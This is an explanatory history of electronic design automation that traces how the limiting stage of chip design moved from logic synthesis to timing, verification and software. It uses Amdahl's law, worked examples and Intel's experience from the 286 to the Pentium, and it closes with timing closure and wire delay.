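# How the limiting stage of chip design moved from logic synthesis to timing, verification and software

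## The stages of chip design and what makes one of them limiting

Chip design turns a description of what an integrated circuit should do into the patterns a factory uses to make it. In the early 1970s engineers and draftsmen did nearly all of this work by hand, on drafting boards and sheets of cut film. Software has since automated one part of the job after another, and the industry that sells this software is called electronic design automation (EDA). According to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002), a trade-magazine history, automation began with the mask patterns that the factory prints, because these contained the most objects to draw. It extended in the 1980s to placing circuit elements and routing the wires between them, and then to logic design.

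By the usual account, once tools made logic design fast, the bottleneck moved to timing, then to verification, and later to power and software. A more exact term than bottleneck is "limiting stage", meaning the stage whose speed-up would most reduce the project's total time or cost. Whether the limiting stage changed in that order, and whether automation caused the change, are open questions. Similar questions apply to AI companies, where AI systems are now taking over research work piece by piece. Answering them requires some knowledge of the stages and a careful definition of what counts as a limit.

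### From specification to software

A project starts from a specification, which lists what the chip must do and its limits on cost, speed, power and size. Bryant, Cheng and colleagues, in *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI*, give the example of a wireless transceiver. Its specification might contain the signal-processing algorithms, a maximum error rate, a power limit and a cost target, but would leave open whether software or dedicated circuits should do the processing. Architects decide this and pass on a plan that divides the work between software and hardware, and the hardware into blocks. They license some of these blocks from other firms or reuse them from earlier chips.

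Designers then write each new block at register-transfer level (RTL), in code that states what passes between the chip's storage elements in each clock cycle. *Design Flow* (2024), a lecture for engineering students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, uses the example of a small circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers in every cycle and adds the result to a running total. The RTL for this circuit is about twenty lines long and does not specify any logic gates or wire lengths.

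Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as a two-input gate. The synthesis tool takes as input the RTL, a set of constraints (most importantly the clock period) and a library that lists each cell's logical function, speed, power draw and physical outline.

Physical design, or place and route, turns the netlist into a layout, which is a file of geometric shapes. A floorplan reserves regions for cells, memories and outside connections and sets out the power grid. Placement positions every cell, keeping heavily connected cells close together and leaving room for wiring. Another tool then builds the branching network that delivers the clock signal to all storage elements at the same moment. Routing plans the remaining wires roughly and then sets their exact paths. A finishing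 step adjusts the shapes to meet the factory's rules on density and spacing.

Timing analysis takes place twice, once on the netlist and once on the layout. It compares the delay along each signal path with the clock period, and engineers call the margin slack. Negative slack means that a signal arrives too late, and engineers must change the constraints, the synthesis script or the RTL. No wires exist yet during the first analysis, so the tool uses a wire-load model, a statistical guess at the delay each connection will add. The second analysis uses delay estimates for the actual wires. If the guess was poor, the design goes back for changes. Engineers repeat these adjustments until every path settles within the clock cycle, a process called timing closure.

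Functional verification checks that a design does what its designers intended, since a chip can meet its timing and still compute the wrong thing. Verification engineers receive the specification and the RTL, and report faults until they judge the design fit to manufacture. Their basic tool is a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated design and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The testbench in the WPI lecture tries thirty pairs of pseudo-random numbers. The circuit it tests takes only twenty lines to describe, but it accepts 65,536 different pairs and its running total can hold 1,024 values, so a complete test would cover about 67 million combinations.

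The lecture also runs the same circuit through OpenLane, a free set of design tools. A single command takes the circuit from RTL to finished layout in 72 numbered steps. These steps don't include simulation, which the student has to do separately because someone must first specify the correct outputs.

Tape-out is the hand-over of the layout file to the manufacturer. Engineers first check that the layout obeys the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit. Cornell University's *ECE 6745 Lab 7* includes both checks as exercises. The factory returns chips some weeks later, and validation engineers test them under extreme working conditions. A serious fault at this point means a respin, which is another round of manufacturing. *Design* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's joint forecast of its technical needs, put the one-off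 cost of masks and test hardware at about a million dollars per design. Manufacturing took weeks and varied little, while design and verification took months or years and were hard to predict.

Many chips are useless without software of their own. A system on chip (SoC), which combines processors, memory and other blocks on one piece of silicon, needs at least firmware, the low-level code that gives instructions directly to the hardware. Programmers work from the architects' plan. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022) describes how they can begin before the chip exists by running their code on a virtual prototype, and how their software ships with the chip.

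Bryant and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the major elements of the flow from RTL to masks had not changed since the late 1980s, and the 2024 WPI lecture teaches much the same sequence. It is therefore reasonable to compare the importance of a stage across decades, even though the tools used in each stage have changed greatly.

### Amdahl's law and a hundred-week project

The method for calculating how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole comes from computer architecture. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building fast computers out of many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run one step after another. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might reduce that fraction by a factor of two, but very probably not by a factor of three. Housekeeping alone therefore limited the overall speed-up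 to a factor of five to seven, however fast the rest became.

Amdahl wrote this argument without an equation. The modern form appears in Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*. Let p be the share of the original time that an improvement touches, and s the factor by which that part becomes faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original job takes time 1, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s. The new time is 1 − p + p/s, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), so a tool that does 40% of a job instantly makes the whole job only 1.67 times as fast. The law also assumes that every part must still be done and that extra output from one part can't replace another, which economists would call zero elasticity of substitution between the parts.

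In an invented example with round numbers, designing a chip takes 100 weeks of work, one stage after another: 40 for logic, 20 for physical design, 25 for verification and 15 for software. A synthesis tool then makes logic design ten times faster, and later a layout tool makes physical design five times faster. Finally, the company starts on a larger chip, made possible by Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip. The larger chip doubles the work in every stage except verification, where the work triples.

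| Weeks of work (invented) | By hand | With synthesis | With layout tool too | Next, larger chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Physical design | 20 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Verification | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Software | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 48 | 121 |
| Verification's share | 25% | 39% | 52% | 62% |

The first step matches the formula. With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, which cuts 100 weeks to 64. An infinitely fast synthesis tool would save only four more weeks. Verification was the second-longest stage at the start and is the longest from this step on, so the next tool to buy would be one that speeds it up.

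### Four ways a new limit arises

Verification takes 25 weeks in every column up to the third column of the table, but its share of the schedule doubles because other stages shrink. This is the first mechanism, the one Amdahl's law describes. It is benign, since the project is 52 weeks shorter than before. An engineer who complains that verification now takes half the schedule may only be describing the effect of good tools for other stages. Amdahl remarked of the sequential bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," and some of the same selection applies to the design stages that remain long.

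In the last column, verification's share rises from 52% to 62% entirely because of the second mechanism, in which a stage's own work grows faster than the chip. If verification had only doubled like the other stages, the total would have been 96 weeks and its share would have stayed at 52%. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed amount of work.

One reason to expect such growth in verification is that a design with n storage bits can be in as many as 2ⁿ states. A chip with twice the transistors probably has about twice the storage bits, so doubling the chip roughly squares the number of states to check. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors presents this as a worst case and notes that simulation catches far more errors in practice than these counts suggest. In 2001, it attributed verification's troubles to both mechanisms, the explosion in functional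 complexity and the earlier success of automation in synthesis, layout and test generation, without specifying how much each contributed. The two are linked, since tools that let a team design a chip twice as large also create the extra verification work.

Absolute figures can, at least in principle, distinguish the two mechanisms where share figures alone cannot, because the stage takes as long as before under the first and longer under the second.

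The third mechanism operates between stages, when a simplification that earlier tools depended on stops being true. Synthesis could run before layout because it used a wire-load model in place of the actual wires. This was acceptable while transistors caused most of a signal's delay, but as transistors shrank, wires came to cause most of it. By 2002, according to Electronic Design, the clean hand-over between logic designers and layout designers was breaking down as a result.

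Suppose this happens on the larger chip in the invented project, and the team has to go through logic and physical design five times before the timing closes. Those two stages together took 16 weeks and now take 80. The project lasts 185 weeks, and verification's share drops to 41%, although it still takes 75 weeks. The new limit is in work that the company had already automated, which nobody would predict by extrapolating the table. Bryant and colleagues make a similar distinction between "problems of the large", which come from the number of transistors on a chip, and "problems of the small", which come from the physics of tiny transistors. The second mechanism is mostly a problem of the large, and the third is mostly a problem of the small.

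A fourth possibility is that an outside change, not automation, makes a stage limiting, even though the design tools arrived earlier. Suppose buyers of the larger chip begin to expect complete operating software with it, and the software stage grows from 30 weeks to 90. Software is now the longest stage, but it would be the longest even if the company had never bought a design tool, since logic by hand would take 80 weeks, verification 75 and physical design 40.

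Imagining the design process without the tools is a useful test for real cases too. Without synthesis, logic would have stayed the longest stage of the first chip, so synthesis did move the limit there. The cases from logic synthesis to embedded software fall under these four mechanisms, though some probably involve more than one. The fourth group can't serve as a precedent for other kinds of automation, because its limits would have appeared anyway and so aren't evidence of what automation does.

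### Effort, calendar time, cost and cause of failure

Stages of chip design overlap, so adding up the weeks spent on each does not give the length of the project. Palma and colleagues describe design as increasingly iterative, with work done in parallel so that problems surface earlier. The right tool for overlapping activities is the critical path, which is the longest chain of activities in which each must wait for the one before. The idea comes from project planning and goes back to Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Path Method* explains that the durations along this chain add up to the shortest time in which the project can finish.

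If the invented project is rearranged this way, verification and physical design both start when the logic is ready, and programmers start on the first day with a virtual prototype. Done by hand, the first chip now takes 65 weeks, 40 for logic and 25 for verification. Physical design and software run alongside these stages and add no time. Synthesis cuts the total to 29 weeks. The layout tool then does not shorten the schedule, because physical design was already finishing before verification. It is still a good purchase for the effort it saves, which is 16 weeks of paid work, or a quarter of what was left.

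Which stage of chip design is limiting can depend on the measure used. At least four are in common use: effort, calendar time, cost, and the kind of fault that makes a respin necessary. Cost does not simply follow effort, because engineers' salaries differ and software licences and computers also cost money.

The 2001 roadmap shows how far these measures can diverge within one document. By headcount, verification was the largest stage, with two or three verification engineers for every designer on the most complex projects. By cost, software was the largest part, at 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems (products with a built-in computer). One list of needs in the same chapter calls verification a bottleneck in crisis and embedded software the most critical challenge to SoC productivity. These statements need not conflict, because the headcount covers the people who build the chip,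 while the 80% covers a whole product, including its code. But a reader who took the headcount to describe one date and the cost share a later one would wrongly conclude that the limit had moved from verification to software, when only the scope of the measurement had changed.

Total design cost is even less useful for identifying the limiting stage. Palma and colleagues report that designing an advanced SoC cost $29 million on the leading manufacturing process of 2006 and $542 million on that of 2020. These totals include architecture, verification, physical design, software, prototypes, validation and the checking of bought-in blocks. The total could have risen eighteenfold with any of these as the limiting stage, or with none of them growing faster than the others.

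Firms also weigh money and time differently. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors separates the cost of a design from its value, which depends on how early the product reaches the market. It estimated, in a calculation it admitted was simplistic, that a week of design time was worth about 1% of a chip's speed at the rate clock speeds were then rising. When time matters this much, a company may sensibly spend heavily on a cheap stage on the critical path and leave an expensive one alone.

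Cause of failure is the hardest of the four to interpret. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a summary of an industry survey, ranks logic and functional faults first among the reasons for respins, ahead of analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a later round with 604 participants, verification takes roughly half of project time, and problems with firmware, safety and security have become more visible. Time and failures both suggest that verification is the limiting stage here, but the two measures can disagree, because a stage can cause most of the failures when teams give it too little time. A respin caused by a functional fault can also be counted against either design or verification, since a designer made the mistake and the verification team missed it.

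## Logic synthesis at Intel, from the 386 to the Pentium

Intel automated logic design over three successive processors, the 386, the 486 and the Pentium, so its records are a good place to check the first step in the usual account. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* is a history by four people who took part in the work. Pat Gelsinger helped design the 386 and then managed the 486, and Desmond Kirkpatrick, Avinoam Kolodny and Gadi Singer built or managed Intel's design tools. They wrote about two decades after most of the events and warn that the history certainly contains errors of memory. Papers from the 1980s and microscope photographs of the chips provide a check on parts of it.

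A processor's control logic is the irregular circuitry that determines what the processor does in each clock cycle. Its datapath consists of the registers, adders and shifters that the data pass through. Intel's engineers designed the datapath by hand on all four chips below, but they gradually handed over the design of the control logic to software.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Control logic, RTL to gates | Control logic, gates to layout |
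|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 1982 | 134,000 | By hand | By hand |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Partly by software | Largely by software |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | By software | By software |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | By software | By software |

### Translating the 286 by hand

Engineers began the 286 with an RTL model in MainSail, a general-purpose programming language. They worked out, block by block, gates and transistors that would behave the same way, and entered these into a computer as schematics, or circuit diagrams. To check the translation, they simulated the schematics and compared each signal with the RTL in each clock cycle. Whenever the design changed, they had to update both the RTL and the schematics. Mask designers then drew the layout from the schematics. Gelsinger recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger* (2019) that the logical and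 physical designs corresponded only loosely, and that reconciling them took a lot of work.

Software already handled one kind of circuit, the programmable logic array. This is a regular grid whose logic function depends on which positions have transistors. An Intel program minimized the logic for each array, and the resulting codes went into the RTL, the schematics and the layout.

Timing caused the most trouble. The 286 team followed strict rules about when signals could change, so logic designers could leave delays to the circuit designers. But the circuit designers had weak tools for finding slow paths, and they discovered most of these paths only after the first chips came back from the factory. To find out which operation needed more time, they slowed the clock until a chip worked, then sped it up while lengthening a single pulse, such as the 49th in a test program. Meanwhile, other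 manufacturers that Intel allowed to produce the 286 made it run faster than Intel's own. Gelsinger and colleagues call this "a minor crisis". Intel responded with static timing analysis, which checks every path without simulating the chip, and first used it on the 386.

Timing was therefore a serious limit at Intel before the company synthesized any RTL. Intel was also late to adopt static timing analysis. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) dates IBM's static timing program to the 1970s.

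### Automatic layout on the 386

Intel had scheduled 50 person-years for the 386, and the project was falling behind. Fairly late, the team decided to let software lay out parts of the chip. The software placed and routed 2,254 gates, containing more than 10,000 transistors, in seven weeks, and the team finished ahead of schedule. Shirriff (2024) reconstructs these events in *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor*, using a 1986 Intel paper and the chip itself.

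A program called TimberWolf, written by a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, placed the cells. It moved them at random and kept the arrangements with shorter wires. Early in the run it also accepted many moves that lengthened the wires, to avoid stopping too soon at a mediocre arrangement, and it accepted fewer as the run went on. Intel could not buy a suitable routing program in 1984, so it wrote its own. Engineers then checked the delay of every signal, chose stronger cells to drive the slow ones, and ran the router again.

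Automatic layout risked making the chip too large, because it takes more space than layout by hand. Shirriff (2023), in *Examining the silicon dies of the Intel 386 processor*, notes that the chip barely fitted the field of view of the machine that printed it, and that the designers had already dropped a planned cache memory for lack of room. A second layer of metal helped, since the router could run horizontal wires in one layer and vertical wires in the other. Rerunning the layout software was also slow. In *Unusual circuits in the Intel 386's standard cell logic* (2025), Shirriff describes a single transistor in a wiring channel, outside the columns of cells, and guesses that someone corrected a fault by hand to avoid many hours of computation on a mainframe.

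Sources disagree on how much of the 386's logic design was done by software. Gelsinger and colleagues write that everything except the outer ring of connections, the data and address paths, the microcode memory and three large logic arrays went through the "synthesis tool chain". But in his 2023 article, which relies mainly on a paper Gelsinger wrote soon after the project, Shirriff writes that engineers converted the RTL into gates and entered them in a schematics program. A dedicated mainframe then compared simulations of the RTL and the gates. In the Computer History Museum interview, Gelsinger dates Intel's first synthesis system to the 486. Most likely, software minimized some of the 386's logic and laid out the cells, while people still did much of the translation from RTL.

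The 2,254 gates were also a small part of the chip. Intel's transistor count included empty positions in memories and arrays. The 386 had only about 181,000 real transistors, and the 10,000 in these gates made up roughly 6% of them. This figure understates the effort saved, because engineers could draw one bit of the datapath and repeat it 32 times, while each piece of control logic was different. In Amdahl's formula, the p for automatic layout is its share of the engineers' work, which was probably much larger than 6%.

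### From RTL to layout on the 486

The 486 reused less of earlier designs than the 386 had. It added a floating-point unit, for arithmetic on fractional numbers, and an eight-kilobyte cache. It also worked on several instructions at once in a pipeline. About a hundred people eventually designed it. Without better tools the team would have had to be much larger, and managers doubted they could find, train and direct so many engineers. So they set out to build RLS ("RTL to Layout Synthesis"), a system that would take control logic from RTL to layout with no schematics in between.

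Most of this system did not exist when the project started in 1986. Gene Hill, who ran microprocessor development, considered running a conservative plan in parallel. He asked Gary Gannot, Intel's representative at Berkeley, whether code written by students was reliable enough for production, and Gannot said yes. Hill took the risk and gave 15 unfilled positions from the design budget to the department that made the tools.

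RLS covered only the control logic, which Gelsinger and colleagues describe as the most complex and tedious part of the logic design. Engineers still designed the datapath by hand for density and speed. The 486's logic also grew less than its transistor count, which rose fourfold, because some of the new transistors were in the cache. The eight-kilobyte cache holds 65,536 bits, which at the usual six transistors per bit would take about 390,000 transistors, or a third of the chip. Gelsinger and colleagues credit RLS with a "stunning acceleration" of the 486, but they give no figures for the time or staff that control logic took with and without it.

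### How synthesis turns a rule into gates

A small invented example illustrates the steps. A processor has to pause when a load from memory or a store to memory is waiting and either the bus or the memory is busy. Let a mean that a load is waiting, b that a store is waiting, c that the bus is busy and d that the memory is busy. In Boolean algebra, ac means "a and c", a + c means "a or c", and c′ means "not c".

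A designer might write the rule in RTL as a series of tests: if a load or store is waiting, pause if the bus is busy, and otherwise pause if the memory is busy.

The first step is to compile this text into logic. The tool sets aside the storage elements, such as a latch that holds the result for the next cycle, and works on the logic between them. The word "otherwise" means "and the bus is not busy", so the rule becomes

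pause = ac + ac′d + bc + bc′d

Minimization removes whatever does not affect the result. The c′ in the second term is unnecessary, because when the bus is busy the first term already makes the processor pause. The same holds for the fourth term. This leaves

pause = ac + ad + bc + bd

Engineers learn to simplify logic functions with a handful of inputs on paper. Espresso, a program from Berkeley, did it for many more inputs. The result still has two levels, with a row of AND gates feeding one OR gate. This form suits a programmable logic array but can become enormous when a function has many inputs.

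The third step restructures the logic into more levels by looking for common factors, much as in school algebra:

pause = (a + b)(c + d)

Each input now appears once instead of twice. If another part of the chip also depends on whether a load or store is waiting, it can use the same a + b. Intel did this work with MIS, an experimental program written by graduate students at Berkeley. MIS produced a network of generic NAND gates, which output 0 only when all their inputs are 1.

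Finally, the tool maps the generic network onto cells in the library. Three NOR gates, which output 1 only when all their inputs are 0, are enough here. One takes a and b, another takes c and d, and the last takes the outputs of the other two. Berkeley developed this mapping step at Intel's request.

In CMOS, the circuit technology of the 386 and its successors, a simple gate needs two transistors per input and an inverter needs two in total, so it is easy to count the transistors saved.

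| Form of the logic | Gates | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| As compiled | 5 NANDs, 1 inverter | 30 |
| Minimized | 5 NANDs | 24 |
| Restructured, in generic gates | 3 NANDs, 5 inverters | 22 |
| Mapped to library cells | 3 NORs | 12 |

Instead of three NORs, a library might offer one cell that computes the inverse of (a + b)(c + d) with eight transistors. Adding an inverter would bring the total to ten. Whether that is better depends on delay as well as area. Cells also come in several strengths. In a 2024 article, Shirriff counted about 70 types of cell on the 386, including small, medium and large versions of the same gate. A larger cell drives a long wire faster but takes longer to respond to its own inputs, so choosing the right size requires an estimate of wire length.

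### Why synthesis needed CMOS and a hardware language

These steps would have been little use on the 286, which Intel built in NMOS, an older technology with only one type of transistor. The output voltage of an NMOS gate depends on the relative strengths of its transistors, so a gate symbol meant little until a designer had chosen the transistor sizes. Designers also saved space with circuits that did not correspond to simple gates. Intel tried and failed to simulate its 8086 processor at gate level in the mid-1970s, partly because standard gate models did not match such circuits.

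CMOS pairs two complementary types of transistor, and its outputs reach the full high or low voltage whatever the transistor sizes. A NOR cell therefore works as a NOR wherever the software puts it, which the mapping step depends on. Intel switched to CMOS largely because the power consumption of NMOS was rising almost exponentially, but the switch also met one of the conditions for automating logic design.

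Synthesis also needed an input with an exact meaning. MainSail worked for simulation but could not precisely describe hardware such as a bus. In 1985 and 1986, engineers from Israel, Oregon and California agreed on a new language, iHDL, in which every construct had a definite equivalent in logic. Without iHDL, someone would have had to re-enter the design in a form the tools could accept, bringing back the errors of manual translation.

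Gelsinger and colleagues call the combination of CMOS, iHDL and synthesis a "magic and powerful triumvirate" and argue that no single element could have transformed productivity. Without synthesis, CMOS and iHDL would only have made hand translation tidier. The dates support their argument. Intel was writing RTL models by 1978, and logic minimization on paper goes back to the 1950s, yet people were still translating RTL into gates by hand in the early 1980s. The date of a single invention is therefore a poor guide to when a stage of design stops being the limit.

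Every project group at Intel wanted its own special cells, and getting the groups to agree on a common library was one of the more political assignments in the company.

### The datapath bottleneck on the Pentium

By the time of the Pentium, synthesizing the control logic was "no longer a problem". Productivity now depended mainly on the datapath, which had become much more complex. The Pentium could start more than one instruction in a cycle, and its floating-point unit had about 15 times the 486's multiplication throughput. Engineers still turned the datapath's RTL into schematics by hand. Turning the schematics into layout was even slower, and this step held the project back.

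The layout designers already had a symbolic editor, which let them place symbols for components and leave the exact shapes to the computer. But many still drew wires and gates polygon by polygon. Basic training and some additional automation tripled their productivity within weeks. The effect on the whole project depends on layout's share of the work, which the authors do not report. If layout had been half of the datapath work, for example, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 for the datapath work.

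Engineers also had to check the datapath schematics against the RTL. They wrote tests to run on both, but simulating the schematics took a great deal of computer time. The tests did not cover every case, so some errors reached the chip. Singer replaced the tests with a mathematical comparison. One program read the transistors in a schematic and derived the logic they performed. Another, originally written for synthesis, put this logic and the RTL into a canonical form, which is identical for any two descriptions of the same function.

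For example, suppose an engineer has drawn the three NOR gates for the pause signal by hand, and the RTL contains the original series of tests. Both descriptions reduce to c + d when a is 1 and to b(c + d) when a is 0. They therefore agree for all 16 combinations of inputs, and nobody has to choose test inputs. IBM's equivalence checker, in production use by 1982, relied on this kind of case-splitting.

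The new method eliminated the work of writing tests for these schematics and cut the computer time to a fraction of what it had been. Tests could check only a sample of cases, while the new method proved that the schematic's logic matched the RTL. Layout work, by contrast, had become faster but still had to be done. The change also differs from the first mechanism of a moving limit, in which a stage takes as long as before while others shrink. The proof covered only the logic between storage elements, and it could not detect errors in the RTL itself, which a faithful schematic would reproduce.

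The datapath seems to have become the bottleneck both because synthesis reduced the effort spent on control logic, which raised the datapath's share of the work, and because the datapath itself grew more complex. If engineers had still been translating control logic by hand, it would probably have remained at least as large a problem as the datapath on a chip of 3.1 million transistors. Synthesis therefore did move the bottleneck, but to the part of logic and layout that Intel had not automated rather than directly to timing or verification.

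Timing and verification both became more pressing on the Pentium. Long connections between distant units made Intel's simple model of wires inadequate for timing analysis. The work of verifying the full chip grew faster than the size of the processor, and a fault in the Pentium's division circuit later drew public attention to the importance of verification.

### Verification before synthesis

Gelsinger and colleagues write that verification was typically the most painful task at each level of design, from layout up to logic. Intel therefore tackled it first and turned to synthesis much later. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account, in which verification becomes the bottleneck after synthesis has made logic design fast. Intel used one of its first RTL models, written in 1978, to check the programs stored on a chip. On the 386, RTL simulation already dominated the design team's computing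 load, although much of the translation into gates was still manual.

Synthesis probably did not create the verification problem, because verification was already using most of the computers. Computing load does not measure engineers' time, however, and a simulation that runs overnight may delay nobody. IBM was ahead of Intel in both logic synthesis and formal equivalence checking, and Darringer and colleagues date its first production use of each to 1982.

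The two orders are easier to reconcile if verification is split into two jobs. Engineers have to check that each translation of the design is faithful, and that the RTL itself does what they intended. Synthesis reduced the first job for control logic because people no longer did the translation by hand, and formal comparison reduced it for the datapath. Neither helped much with the second job, which required someone to decide what the chip should do and which grew with every processor. When the paper was written, RTL simulation consumed more than 80% of Intel's computing resources for design.

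Some of the known errors in the history are small and do not affect the main sequence of events. The magazine version labels a photograph of a later chip, the 386 SL, as the original 386, as Shirriff's 2023 article points out. The history also describes a video for universities as a record of the 486 project made at its end. The summary on the cassette's cover, which *Pat Gelsinger on the design and development of the Intel 80386 microprocessor* reproduces, shows that the video was about the 386 and that the 486 was still "upcoming".

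The datapath story has some authority because it comes from Singer, who was in charge of design automation for the Pentium. But Singer also developed the formal comparison, and people who solve a problem have some reason to remember it as a large one. The history doesn't record the hours spent on each stage, which could show how large this problem was.

### The spread of commercial synthesis

IBM had begun work on its own synthesis program in 1979 and used it on mainframe chips three years later. Its developers had noticed that the program's circuits only had to meet the same requirements for speed, area and testing as the engineers' own, which weren't optimal either. Automation also created new work, because a trivial change to the RTL could produce a completely different set of gates and waste any adjustments made to the old ones. IBM's next system, begun in 1989, could compare the old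 and new designs and protect the parts that had not changed.

Companies without large tool departments got synthesis tools from the EDA industry. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 4* traces the best-known one to General Electric, where a group including Aart de Geus wrote a program called SOCRATES for the company's own chips. When General Electric lost interest in semiconductors, de Geus persuaded it to invest $1 million in a new company, which started in 1986 and soon took the name Synopsys. Its first product was a rewritten version of SOCRATES.

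De Geus recalls that the program turned a written function into a netlist in 20 minutes, usually with fewer gates than a person would use. People were very good at this with three or four gates, struggled with 30, and had no hope with 300. Engineers at the computer maker Sun Microsystems supplied a circuit they had already designed, and within minutes the program returned one that was 30% smaller and 30% faster. They did not believe it, and took two or three weeks to confirm that it was correct. This is a founder's memory of a successful sales visit, so the 30% is unlikely to be typical. The weeks of checking may matter more, because the program had shortened the work of designing the circuit but not the work of checking it.

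Berkeley helped the technology spread by giving its software away. Commercial suppliers then standardized the combination Intel had put together: a hardware language, a cell library and a synthesis program. A manufacturer could publish a library for its factory, and a company with no factory could synthesize its RTL into those cells and have the chip made. This became the basis of the fabless chip industry. The large companies also gradually gave up their own languages. By 2000, IBM had moved to VHDL and Verilog, the two industry standards, and Intel replaced iHDL with Verilog in 2005.

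As the tools matured, their makers paid more attention to the speed of the circuits they produced. Soon after the first production use, IBM's engineers learned that their program needed a built-in timing analyzer so that it could trade area against delay. Later versions of Synopsys's program also searched for the longest signal path in a circuit and tried to shorten it. Synthesis programs now helped determine how fast a chip would run, using estimates of wiring that had not yet been laid out.

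## Timing closure in the 1990s

Logic synthesis chose gates before layout had fixed the lengths of the wires, so it relied on wire-load models to estimate them. A gate takes longer to charge a long wire than a short one. Once wires caused much of the delay on a chip, errors in these estimates forced design teams to send finished layouts back to synthesis, often several times.

### Wire-load models

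A wire-load model is a table of expected wire capacitances that chip manufacturers compiled from past designs. Capacitance is the charge needed to change a wire's voltage by a given amount. For each gate output, the synthesis program counted the inputs connected to it (the fanout) and looked up the expected capacitance. Pedram's *Logical-Physical Co-design for Deep Submicron Circuits* describes tables indexed by fanout and the size of the surrounding block. Two outputs with the same fanout in the same block got the same value, even if their gates were later placed at opposite corners.

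A wrong estimate of a wire's length matters more when the wire makes up more of the load. The rest of the load comes from the inputs of the next gates, and the cell library specifies it. If a wire turns out twice as long as predicted, the true load is 20% higher than planned when the wire was a fifth of the planned load, and 60% higher when it was three-fifths.

In the 1990s, manufacturers named their processes after the approximate length of a transistor's gate, in micrometres (µm). According to Bryant and colleagues, wire-load models worked reasonably well down to 0.5 µm because wires were still a modest part of the load. In later processes, the transistors' inputs were smaller and the wires were closer together, with more capacitance between their sides.

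The tables also gave only a typical value. Ho, Mai and Horowitz explain in *The Future of Wires* that most wires have close to the predicted load, but a long tail of wires far exceeds it. A better formula would not have helped much. Bryant and colleagues plot wire length against fanout for a 0.18 µm design, and the two show almost no correlation.

Total wire length is still fairly easy to predict, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the sum. But the slowest path limits the clock speed, and overestimates on other paths don't offset an underestimate on that one. If a table badly underestimates one wire in a hundred, a path through 20 wires has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them.

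### Static timing analysis

Simulation reveals a slow path only if a test happens to use it, so IBM wrote a static timing program for its 3081 mainframe that needed no tests. Darringer and colleagues describe how the program sorted the blocks of logic so that each came after the blocks that fed it, and calculated when signals would arrive at every point. A gate's output arrives at the latest arrival time among its inputs plus the gate's delay. The program also calculated the latest time each signal could arrive without missing the end of the clock cycle, and subtracted the arrival time to get the slack.

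Suppose a gate takes 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second, or ps) and its two inputs arrive at 300 and 450 ps. Its output is ready at 550 ps. If the logic after it needs another 500 ps and the clock period is 1,000 ps, the output must be ready by 500 ps, so its slack is −50 ps.

The method is fast because it never lists the paths. A circuit with 20 stages of two gates, where each gate feeds both gates of the next stage, has only 40 gates but more than a million paths. This speed later made it practical to run the analysis inside a synthesis program after every change. In 1990, IBM began a new timing program, EinsTimer, as a component that synthesis and placement tools could share. It recalculated only the times affected by a change.

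IBM's first timing analysis program counted only the delay of the blocks, and its developers added wire delay as it became significant. Before layout, however, wire delays were still estimates, so the slack calculated from them was also an estimate, no matter how fast the analysis ran.

### The delay of a long wire

Wires have resistance as well as capacitance. If a wire has resistance r and capacitance c per millimetre, a wire of length L has total resistance R = rL and total capacitance C = cL. The charge for each piece of the wire has to flow through all the resistance before it. The average piece is halfway along, so its charge passes through half of R, which gives

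wire delay ≈ ½RC = ½rcL²

Doubling the wire's length therefore quadruples the delay. Ho and colleagues use this formula and add one gate delay for the gate that drives the wire. Textbooks often replace the ½ with 0.4, which gives the time the far end takes to reach half its final voltage.

Gate delay can be measured in units of the time an inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. Under worst-case heat and voltage, this delay is about 500 ps per micrometre of gate length, so it falls in proportion as gates shrink. Narrowing a wire, however, raises its resistance because it reduces the wire's cross-section.

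The table below applies these rules to two processes. The gate delays, wire widths and metal resistivities follow Ho and colleagues. The other figures are simplifying assumptions: a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre in both processes, aluminium wires with a square cross-section in the older one, and copper wires twice as tall as wide in the newer one.

| | 0.5 µm process | 0.18 µm process |
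|---|---|---|
| Gate delay | 250 ps | 90 ps |
| Wire width | 1 µm | 0.36 µm |
| Resistance per millimetre | 33 ohms | 85 ohms |
| Wire across the chip, 10 mm in both | 330 ps, or 1.3 gate delays | 850 ps, or 9.4 gate delays |
| Wire inside a block, 2 mm shrinking to 0.72 mm | 13 ps, or 0.05 gate delays | 4.4 ps, or 0.05 gate delays |

The wire inside a block shortens with the rest of the circuit, and its delay falls as fast as gate delay. The wire across the chip stays 10 mm long because designers fill the freed space with more logic. Its delay, measured in gate delays, grows about seven times over three process generations. This is close to the doubling per generation that Horowitz (2000) projected in *VLSI Scaling* for fixed-length wires in later processes.

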